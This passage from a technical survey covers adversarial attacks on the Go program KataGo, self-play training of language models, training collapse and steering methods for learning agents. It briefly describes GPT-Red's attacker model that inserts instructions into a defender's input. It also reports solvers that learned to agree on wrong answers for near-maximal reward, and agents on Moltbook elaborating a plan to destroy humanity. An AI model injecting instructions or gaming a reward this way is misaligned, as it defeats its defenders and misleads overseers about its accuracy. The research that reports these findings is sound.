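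The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. The ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Even so, the successful attacks on the first two defences used only a fraction of the computing power behind the agents they beat, from less than 5% for the separately trained adversary to 26% for the last adversary in the nine rounds.

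In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the newer ring attack to the training games. The May 2024 network in the table had trained on some of these positions, but it still lost to a version of the ring attack that used a larger ring. In their study, published at a conference in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues still reported that no defence had withstood attackers who adapt to it.

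### Why a failed search proves little

A network that beats one adversary in every test game may still be exploitable. After KataGo had trained on attack positions for a few months, the original ring adversary won none of 50 games against one network that was using only 32 visits. This result is compatible with a win rate of up to 5.8% for that adversary, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues then trained the same adversary for another 1,155 chip-days, and it won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 visits.

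A search can also fail because the adversary gets stuck. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the victims they trained against. Someone who stopped after round 8 might have concluded that KataGo was becoming safe, but the ninth adversary beat its own victim and all the earlier ones. The starting point also matters. Tseng and colleagues began some searches from an early adversary that had not yet learned the ring trick, to encourage new kinds of attack, and one of these searches found the gift attack.

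Years of ordinary use are also weak evidence that an agent has no exploitable weaknesses. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it or used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did.

Every practical Go program can be exploited to some degree, because perfect play is out of reach. How hard it is to find a winning adversary is therefore more informative than whether one exists. A report of a search that found none should include the computing power used, the access to the victim, the number of separate starting points and the victim's amount of search. The result is stronger evidence if the same method has already beaten a similar agent, since that shows the method can work.

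Samvelyan describes MADRID, which searches for game situations in which a trained agent makes mistakes. It doesn't need to train an opponent, so it is faster than methods that do, and it works with any kind of agent.

### Would more self-play close the gaps?

More self-play can't help in the lever game, because an agent that always pulls the same 1.0 lever already gets the highest possible score. The Hanabi agents that scored 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 with others also had little left to gain from self-play.

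The argument for self-play is stronger in two-player zero-sum games, because idealised versions of it converge to a Nash equilibrium. Self-play should also train away any weakness that is easy to discover, but KataGo's opponent in self-play has the same weaknesses it does. If neither side has learned that large rings of stones are vulnerable, neither attacks them, and the games contain few examples from which to learn this.

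The transformer experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The experiment showed that the ring weakness doesn't depend on convolutional networks, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. But the transformer also learned from self-play, so the weakness could come from deep learning more generally. A better test would use an agent of similar strength that learned in some other way, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying PSRO or the method behind DeepNash.

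The adversary also complicates the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which strong strategies rarely form cycles. KataGo, the adversary and the amateurs form a cycle, so the simplified version with separate layers would put all three in the same layer. A search using a moderate amount of compute can therefore find a cycle that matters in practice. A population of strong self-play agents would probably not include such an adversary unless some members were trained to find weaknesses, as AlphaStar's exploiters were.

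Changing self-play has helped more than prolonging it. Training in varied kitchens improved coordination with unfamiliar partners, and games against adversaries protected KataGo from the attacks it had trained against. Most of the computing power goes into producing enough different attacks. In the nine rounds with KataGo, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

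A similar problem appears with language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together. The attacker tried to insert instructions that the defender would wrongly follow. The defender became steadily more resistant even to attacks it hadn't trained on. But the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and training them against several defenders at once made the attacks more diverse.

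## Keeping language models stable when they write their own training tasks

Language models often learn to reason by attempting problems that people wrote and earning a reward when the final answer is right. Good problems are expensive, so several research groups now have the model write problems as well as solve them. In the proposer role it writes a task, and in the solver role it attempts it. Each role affects what the other learns from, like the attacker and defender in GPT-Red. The tasks can get harder as the solver improves, but mistakes can also build up, because a model that has learned from bad tasks then writes the next ones.

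### Rewards for writing and for solving

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model in both roles on short Python programs. A deduction task, for example, works like this:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
2. Python runs the program. If it runs without an error, its output becomes the correct answer.
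3. The solver sees the program and the input, and tries several times to predict the output.
4. Both roles receive rewards, and the shared model learns from both.

In other tasks, the solver has to find a suitable input or the program itself. It earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.5 for a wrong one, or 1 for a badly formatted one. If a share $\bar s$ of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer earns

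$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar s = 0 \text{ or } \bar s = 1 \\ 1 - \bar s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts per task, this reward is highest on average for tasks that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. If $s$ is the true success rate, the expected reward is $(1-s) - (1-s)^8$. Harder tasks earn more if the solver succeeds at least once, but very hard ones often earn nothing because it fails every attempt. At a 5% success rate, that happens about two times in three.

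R-Zero, another system from 2025, rewards its proposer most for tasks that the solver gets right half the time. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Chae, Alam and Rastogi tried the same rule in Absolute Zero, and validation accuracy fell by 2%. They suspect that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of the system. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar loop for questions that require searching, but updates the proposer and the solver in turn.

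In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Each side's moves create problems for the other, so the method needs no proposer. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1.

### Reported gains and surprises

Absolute Zero raised the average scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Although all the training tasks were about code, average scores in mathematics rose by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter model and 15.2 points for a coding model of the same size.

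SPIRAL raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5% without training the model on problems like those in the benchmarks. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%, so the improvement isn't just due to seeing games.

The starting model matters, however. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points from SPIRAL. Ding (2026) notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that even random rewards can improve some base models, which haven't had this instruction training. Improvement over the base model is therefore weak evidence that a model learned anything from its self-written tasks. Comparing the results with those of another training method on the same base model is more informative.

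Both systems also behaved in unexpected ways. In Absolute Zero, models began to write step-by-step plans as comments in their code. A Llama model occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning and called the "uh-oh moment". The rewards depend only on the tasks and the answers, so they don't discourage such reasoning.

In SPIRAL, an early version stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty thoughts before its moves. Liu and colleagues prevented this by subtracting the average result for each game and side from the reward. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3, for example, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model is also rewarded for the advantage of going first.

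### Falling entropy and the range of answers

Policy entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.08 bits. Chae and colleagues found that entropy fell during Absolute Zero training in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and that it stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role. When they stopped updating the proposer role in the smaller model, entropy fell less.

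A model with low entropy may answer more reliably but find fewer different solutions. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 20% of attempts, and after training it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 20% to 45%, but its average pass@32 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

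Chae and colleagues found a much milder version of this pattern. Their trained models did better than the base models when given few attempts. The base models did better with many attempts, but that difference was not statistically significant. They also argue that self-play can't produce solutions that have zero probability under the base model. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so in practice the limit applies to solutions too rare to turn up during training.

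### The task filter matters more than the reward

When self-play collapses, developers usually try to fix the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether it is more important to control which tasks enter training. They used Qwen3-4B-Base for both roles, and the solver had to predict the output of Python programs. They varied three things:

- **The filter.** When it was on, a task entered training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. When it was off, any task in a readable format could enter.
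- **The solver's reward.** The solver earned a reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. With 16 attempts, an answer that appeared 12 times earned 12/16, whether or not it was correct.
- **The proposer's answer key.** The proposer earned more when the solver did badly, as judged either by Python's output or by the output that the proposer itself had claimed.

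A repeat of the experiment used a tiny programming language with 15 operators, in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. The untrained model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language.

| Filter | Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
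| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the filter improved and every run without it collapsed. With the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer in every attempt. Within about 200 steps, it earned almost the maximum reward while nearly all its answers were wrong. Pu and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't filter out bad tasks by itself, because attempts can agree most easily on ambiguous tasks.

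Solvers rewarded for true answers failed for another reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays numbers, so there was no stable answer to learn. This explains why the solvers stopped improving, but only partly explains why they ended up far below the untrained model.

In the tiny language, solvers with the true-answer reward stayed near their starting level even without the filter, because a program there can't have an ambiguous output. So the conclusion that no reward is sufficient without a filter depends on the environment. The study also reports only one score per condition, so we can't tell how much the results vary between seeds. The difference between 67% and 0.7% is clear, but smaller differences may be due to chance.

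### When a proposer with the true answers makes things worse

Training can collapse sooner when the program scores a proposer's tasks against the true answers. Without the filter, the Python run with this kind of proposer and a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed in fewer steps than the run in which the proposer relied on its own claims, though both ended near zero. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since one might expect the true answers to make the proposer safer.

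They attribute this to the better-informed proposer writing clean, well-defined programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree. The solver gets no extra reward for agreeing on the right answer, so it reaches worthless agreement sooner. With the filter on, the same combination scored 67%.

The paradox concerns only how fast the model collapses, and it may not hold everywhere. In the tiny language, access to true answers was associated with less damage: the run whose proposer had it ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the other run.

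### How many bad tasks are too many

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the invalid Python tasks through the filter. In these runs, the solver earned rewards for agreement and the proposer used its own answer key. When 5% of the invalid tasks got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test tasks fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was 65.1% when 20% got through and 0.4% when 40% did.

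An average over several kinds of test hid this collapse. At 40%, the average was 32.9%, slightly above the 31.3% at the start of training.

In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of invalid tasks through. Test accuracy stayed close to that of a strictly filtered run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% in the strictly filtered run. The same leak had done almost no damage when present from the start. Either late leaks are more harmful or results vary a lot between runs, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

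Even with a strict filter, the solver eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new tasks were suitable, and the solver had learned what it could from the stored ones. Relaxing the filter didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

### Why adding problems can cause collapse

Agreement rewards can also fail when people write all the problems. Ding tried to explain a finding by He and colleagues that training on majority votes was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed with 512 or more.

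In Ding's model, each problem $i$ has two possible answers, and the model's preference between them, measured in log-odds, is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ affects only that problem, while $v$ affects all of them, like a habit of giving short answers or a favourite number. The coupling $\lambda$ sets how strong this shared influence is. Rewarding the majority of three attempts strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. If $p$ is the probability of one of the two answers, the average push towards it is

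$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only one $N$th of the training signal, while $v$ receives a push from every problem. A small random bias in $v$ grows as long as most problems are undecided, with $p$ between about 21% and 79%, and shrinks once they are settled. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, so the shared bias has more time to grow until it determines all the answers. In simulations, this happens above roughly

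$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(0.096 / F(p_0)\big)}$$

problems, where $p_0$ is the model's initial probability for its preferred answer and 0.096 is the largest possible value of $F$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is about 500 problems if $p_0$ is 62% and about 4,500 if it is 73%. Halving $\lambda$ multiplies the limit by four.

Ding tested the mechanism on a small neural network that compares sums of digits. A version built without any shared influence never collapsed, and adding one made it collapse. This is good evidence that shared influence causes the collapse, at least in this network.

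The theory is less useful for forecasting. Predictions based on the untrained network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. They ranked the cases fairly well by risk, but one network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced didn't preserve accuracy, because the network learned another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding didn't test any pretrained language models or include a proposer.

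Pu and colleagues' filtered runs show that training with an agreement reward can remain stable for hundreds of steps. The filter may have helped by keeping the number of tasks low, or by removing tasks on which the model would have stayed undecided. Neither paper tests these explanations.

### Letting a slower copy vote

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, found that taking more attempts per problem delayed collapse but didn't prevent it. Their method adds votes from a copy of the model that changes slowly. After each update, the copy's parameters $\theta_k$ move a little towards those of the current model, $\theta_q$:

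$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q$$

The copy provides a quarter of the votes, for example 8 of 32. A second step discards answers with unusually low entropy before the vote, since these often come from an overconfident model.

In the M-GRPO experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on mathematics problems without seeing the answers. With ordinary majority-vote training, its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 61.5% to a peak of 79.2%, then fell to 47.5% by the end. With M-GRPO, it ended at 79.7%, or 79.75% with the entropy filter. These final scores are only about half a point above the majority-vote peak, so most of the benefit is that the developer doesn't have to stop training at the right moment.

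The copy delays a shared error but can't block it permanently. With $m = 0.99$, half of its weight comes from the last 69 updates, so it follows the model if the error persists. If all 24 current attempts agree on a wrong answer, the copy's 8 votes can't change the result. Bai and colleagues used existing problems, so they didn't test whether the method works when a proposer keeps changing the tasks.

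### Drift without any learning

Researchers use the word "collapse" for several processes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Process | What changes | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse during training | One model's weights, at every update | Reward rises while accuracy falls |
| Drift in conversation | Only the text that the models read | New words, but few new ideas |
| Decline over generations | Each new model learns from an older one's text | Rare facts and phrases disappear |

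*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between models with fixed weights. In the main test, three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds without a topic or goal. Their vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they said stayed close to where it started. The average cosine distance between the first 10 rounds and the last 500 was 0.192, where 0 means that the numerical representations of their meaning point in the same direction.

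The researchers tried 13 remedies, including different prompts, mixed groups of models and more randomness, and none reliably broadened the conversations. Training one model for diversity made separate conversations differ more, but only because each repeated different nonsense. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the tests could have missed modest improvements.

A single model that kept responding to its own text levelled off in a similar way, so interaction between models isn't necessary for the effect. The models' content also seems to have been narrow from the start. On a measure of content variety, they scored 0.313 below human discussions on Reddit but lost only 0.020 over a conversation. This comparison is rough because the text was divided differently for the two figures.

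*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes troubling posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and some added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation. These examples show that agents can reinforce one another's ideas, but not how often they do.

The paper also argues that a completely isolated society of agents can't keep improving and stay safe. Its theory assumes that agents repeatedly retrain on their own output, which posting on a network doesn't involve. If a type of safe answer makes up one in $N$ of the model's outputs, a sample of $N$ outputs misses it about 37% of the time, and nothing in the next round of training then preserves it directly. A model could plausibly lose safe behaviour this way, but the proof needs further assumptions about how the probabilities change. The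 more general result it uses shows only that information about human values can't increase in isolation, so it could stay the same.

### Decline over generations

Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models can deteriorate when each one trains on text generated by the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the deterioration depends on replacing the old data. If developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it, the error stays bounded.

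A simple example shows why. Suppose that each generation estimates an average from new samples, and that one batch of samples gives an error with variance $V$. If each generation sees only samples drawn from the previous estimate, the errors add up to $kV$ after $k$ generations. If it uses all the data so far, the $k$th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the total, and the variance is

$$V\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots + \tfrac1{k^2}\right) < 1.65\,V$$

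After 100 generations, the variance is $100V$ if developers replace the old data and $1.63V$ if they keep it, even though only 1% of the kept data is original. The two findings are therefore compatible, and a forecast depends on whether developers keep or replace old data.

Neither result applies directly to Absolute Zero, because Python adds correct answers that didn't come from the model. Kong and colleagues suggest that the processes could combine if developers train new models on conversations that have already narrowed, but they didn't test this.

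### Checks to run, in order

1. **Find an outside test of correctness.** Neither role should be able to influence it. It could be a program that runs code, a proof checker or a few hundred answers labelled by people. If the solver's reward comes from agreement, the developer should regularly compare it with this test. In Pu and colleagues' runs, the gap between the two widened before test accuracy fell.

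2. **Filter the tasks before they enter training.** Two runs of a program may not be enough. One that prints either of two values at random gives the same output twice half of the time, but eight times in a row only once in 128. The developer should also record how many tasks are suitable for training. A very low share means that the proposer is running out of useful tasks. A sudden rise isn't necessarily good news, since the share rose in Pu and colleagues' tests only where training had already collapsed.

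3. **Track entropy separately for the proposer and the solver.** Falling entropy doesn't prove that training is failing, because a model that learns correct answers also becomes more certain. But a sharp drop is a reason to test accuracy more often.

4. **Measure held-out accuracy on problems that the proposer didn't write.** Each kind of problem needs its own score, because an average can hide a collapse. Testing with many attempts per problem shows whether the model is losing solutions that it used to find.

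5. **Set a stopping rule before the run starts.** For example, the developer could test every 50 steps, stop if accuracy is more than 6 points below its best value twice in a row, and go back to the best checkpoint. In the run where the filter began to leak after step 150, accuracy was down to 42.0% at step 450 and 48.1% at step 500, so this rule would have stopped training at step 500. The chosen checkpoint then needs a final test on new problems, because the best of many scores is partly luck.

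## Steering what the agents learn

Task filters keep bad data out of a run, and stopping rules keep collapses from lasting long. To steer agents toward a particular outcome, a developer can also change the rewards, the learning rule or the available actions. These interventions differ in what they guarantee.

| Intervention | What the developer does | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Penalises departures from human play | Very little; it shifts probabilities |
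| Payments | Adds rewards that favour a chosen outcome | With low-regret learners, a limit on how often they depart from it |
| Opponent shaping | Makes agents account for how others will learn | Nothing in general; it shifts probabilities |
| Action limits and shields | Blocks certain actions | That the blocked actions never happen |
| Penalties | Subtracts reward for a named behaviour | Nothing in general; it shifts probabilities |
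| Pauses and rollbacks | Stops the run and restores earlier policies | A limit on how long a detected problem lasts |

### Why agents trained from scratch struggle in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, and the support order has to match the attack exactly. In the no-press version, players can't talk. If a game ends in a draw, a player with $C_i$ centres scores $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$, so equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3%.

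In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, through self-play without human data. In a zero-sum, two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players with a luck-adjusted average score of 78%. They then tested single agents in the seven-player game against six copies of another. SearchBot is an older agent that plans with networks trained on human games.

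| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot does far worse among DORAs than DORA does among SearchBots, so DORA isn't simply weak. Each seems to rely on conventions the other doesn't share, and two DORA runs with different seeds don't share the same conventions either. The agent in the last two rows began with networks trained on human games, and during training it considered only moves proposed by the original human-trained network. This helped it greatly among human-like players but not among DORAs.

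### Anchoring agents to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL, a method that keeps an agent close to human play while it plans. A network first learns an anchor policy $\tau_i$ by imitating recorded human games. In the search for a good move, each player then maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \tau_i)$$

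where $u_i$ is the expected reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has the same form as in magnetic mirror descent, with human play as the magnet. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best choice is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, and B earns 0.1 more. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent plays B 22% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it plays B 40% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ it almost always plays B. The agent therefore departs further from human habits as the gain from doing so grows relative to $\lambda$.

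Jacob and colleagues proved that the divergence between the agent's average policy and the anchor is at most $D/\lambda$ in the long run, where $D$ is an upper bound on the rewards. This limit is weak, so a developer can't rely on the anchor to rule out a particular move. With rewards of at most 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, it allows a divergence as high as 10, which would let an agent always play a move that people choose once in 22,000 times.

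In tests on Diplomacy, the results were much better than this bound. Jacob and colleagues found that with $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored slightly higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders slightly better. In a mixed pool of eight agents, its average score was 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar search without the penalty. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

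### Anchoring throughout training

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that agents without a continuing penalty for departing from human play moved away from it as training went on, even if they had started from a policy that imitated it. The paper's two agents, both called Diplodocus, kept the penalty throughout self-play.

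They also replaced the single $\lambda$ with a range of values. During planning, the agent assumes that some players stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue reward. It then chooses its own move with a low $\lambda$. This makes sense because the agent needs to predict human play accurately and respond to it well, and the best partner for a human doesn't necessarily play like one.

The researchers tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. The ranks cover the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games.

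| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, which gives standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the difference between Diplodocus and DORA is clear but the one between Diplodocus and BRBot is not. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus outplays the best humans. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games early by mistake.

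DORA's average of 13% is close to the 14.3% that equal players would get, so training from scratch produced a mediocre partner. Doing better requires a large set of human games, which doesn't exist for many tasks. The anchor also carries over human mistakes, and it doesn't help if the agent's future partners follow different conventions from the people in the data.

### Subsidising a better equilibrium

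When agents could settle on either of two equilibria, a developer can pay them to choose the better one. Suppose two agents each hunt stag or hare, with these payoffs:

| | Other plays stag | Other plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| Plays stag | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Plays hare | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other agent plays stag with probability $q$, stag is worth $4q$ and hare $3(1-q)$. Stag is the better reply if $q > 3/7$, or about 43%. Now suppose the developer pays a subsidy $s$ to any agent that plays stag, whatever the other does. The condition becomes

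$$4q + s > 3(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > \frac{3-s}{7}$$

A subsidy of 1 lowers the threshold to 2/7, or about 29%. A subsidy above 3 makes stag dominant, meaning it is the better choice even if the other agent never plays it.

The smaller subsidy only changes how likely the agents are to end up hunting stag. Suppose both agents start with the same probability of playing stag, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and gradually move towards the better reply. They end up hunting stag in 57% of runs without a subsidy and in 71% with a subsidy of 1. If they have already learned to play hare 95% of the time, a subsidy of 1 has no lasting effect, because it takes a subsidy of more than 2.65 to move them to stag.

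The developer can remove the extra reward once both agents reliably play stag, since neither then gains by switching back. The outcome depends on the history of the run, as it does with a temporary rise in exploration. Moonshot AI's temporary reward for creating sub-agents followed a similar schedule. If the extra reward stays in place, it becomes part of what the agents optimise, so they may do whatever earns it even when that no longer helps.

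### Steering any learner with low regret

The developer can spend less by paying mostly for failed attempts to cooperate. In the stag hunt, the developer could pay an agent $3 + \alpha$ if it plays stag while the other plays hare, and only a small bonus $\alpha$ if both play stag. Playing stag is then always better than playing hare by at least $\alpha$, and once both agents play stag, the developer pays each only $\alpha$.

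Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, generalised this idea. They consider a mediator who watches a game and pays the players, with game payoffs between 0 and 1. If the target is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, player $i$ receives

$$p_i = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if everyone plays the target} \\ 1 + \alpha & \text{if } i \text{ plays it and someone else does not} \\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ does not play it} \end{cases}$$

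This makes the target action better by at least $\alpha$ in every round, whatever the others do. A player who departs from it with average probability $\delta$ therefore has an average regret of at least $\alpha\delta$. If the player's average regret, counting the payments, is at most $r$, then

$$\delta \le \frac{r}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{average payment} \le \alpha + \frac{r}{\alpha}$$

where the payment bound is for two players. It is lowest at $\alpha = \sqrt r$. With a regret of 0.01, for example, each player departs from the target at most 10% of the time and receives at most 0.2 per round. With a regret of 0.0001, these limits fall to 1% and 0.02.

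For typical learners, $r$ shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average payment shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ and the total payment grows as $T^{3/4}$. A run that is 10,000 times as long therefore requires up to 1,000 times the total payment. The theorem limits the share of play that departs from the target over the whole run, but it doesn't guarantee that the last policy is on target.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that no fixed total budget is enough for every low-regret learner. In their counterexample, the players stay at the worse equilibrium unless the mediator offers enough to make it unattractive. Whenever it does, they collect at least some of the money, and they go back when the budget runs out, all while keeping their regret low. The total cost therefore has to grow when low regret is all that is known about the learners. But a developer who knows that the agents use Hedge can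 move them to stag permanently with a temporary subsidy.

The guarantee also requires the mediator to know the game and a bound on the players' regret, and the players to treat payments like any other reward. If the target equilibrium requires players to randomise, the mediator may have to recommend actions to them as well as pay them. If the mediator doesn't know the best equilibrium in advance, it can search for it while steering, but average payments then shrink only as $T^{-1/6}$.

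In games with several moves, a mediator who can see complete policies gets the same rates as before, but one who sees only the moves played can't steer some games if each payment has a fixed cap. Some of the payments that would change a player's choice apply only in situations that rarely occur, so they have to be very large to have any effect. If the cap can grow with the length of the run, $T$, steering is possible again, but the average payment shrinks only as $T^{-1/8}$, so the total grows as $T^{7/8}$.

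In a simulation, these payments are just numbers added to the reward. When the agents belong to different owners, the payments cost real money, and the developer also has to know what those agents are trying to achieve.

Messages without payments can make agents' behaviour more regular, but they don't determine which outcome the agents reach. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), small language models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When the models could exchange a sentence before each move, cooperation rates followed smoother trends for most combinations of model and scenario, though a smooth trend can also be one of steady defection. The models were not learning during the games, so the study concerns behaviour after training.

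### Accounting for the other agent's next learning step

An ordinary learner treats the other agents' policies as fixed when it updates its own. A learner that uses opponent shaping instead accounts for how its update will change what the others learn. The best-known opponent-shaping method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018.

Suppose the first agent plays an action with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, and their expected rewards are $V_1$ and $V_2$. The first agent assumes that the second will take a step of size $\eta$ towards higher reward, which changes $q$ by $\eta\, \partial V_2 / \partial q$. It then changes $p$ in the direction

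$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial p} + \eta\, \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial q} \cdot \frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial p\, \partial q}$$

The first term is the ordinary update. The second multiplies how much the first agent benefits from a higher $q$ by how much a higher $p$ encourages the second agent to raise $q$.

In the more common version of the stag hunt, an agent that hunts hare gets 3 even if the other hunts stag. The first agent's reward is then $V_1 = 4pq + 3(1-p)$, and an ordinary learner moves towards stag only if $4q - 3 > 0$, or $q > 75\%$. The LOLA update is $4q - 3 + 16\eta p$, where the last term reflects that hunting stag makes the other agent more likely to do so. If $\eta = 0.1$ and both agents start with the same probability of hunting stag, the threshold falls to about 54%.

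The same method doesn't help in the first version, where both agents get zero reward if their choices differ. When both agents have the same $q$, the update is $(1 + 7\eta)(7q - 3)$, so the threshold is still 3/7. Below this threshold, each agent's expected reward is higher if the other hunts hare, so the extra term pushes both towards hare.

Shaping can make outcomes worse, because an agent shapes others for its own benefit. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Driving straight makes the other driver more likely to swerve, so the extra term pushes an agent towards driving straight. If both agents learn this way, they become more likely to crash.

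### Evidence that shaping changes which equilibrium agents reach

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (May 2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, studied Meta-MAPG, a relative of LOLA that accounts for several future learning steps. It adds two corrections to the ordinary update, one for how an agent's current policy affects its own later learning and one for how it affects its peers' learning. They measured how often agents enter the basin of a cooperative equilibrium, the set of policies from which learning leads to that equilibrium.

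In small games, they compared the two corrections over 100 paired seeds.

| Learning rule | Cooperation in stag hunt | Cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning correction | 42% | 32% |
| With both corrections | 42% | 37% |

The whole gain comes from the peer-learning correction. On a grid of 441 starting points in the stag hunt, the full method turned 72 failures into successes without causing any new failures. Larger steps alone don't explain the gain, since ordinary learning with equally large early updates reached cooperation from only about 27% of starting points. But even with both corrections, the agents failed to cooperate in most runs.

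The correction also changes where learning converges, so the final policies may not be an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues suggest turning the correction off once the agents are in the right basin of attraction. They proved that ordinary learning then converges to the equilibrium if the agents are close enough to it when the correction is turned off and stay nearby. In the stag hunt, turning it off made no noticeable difference.

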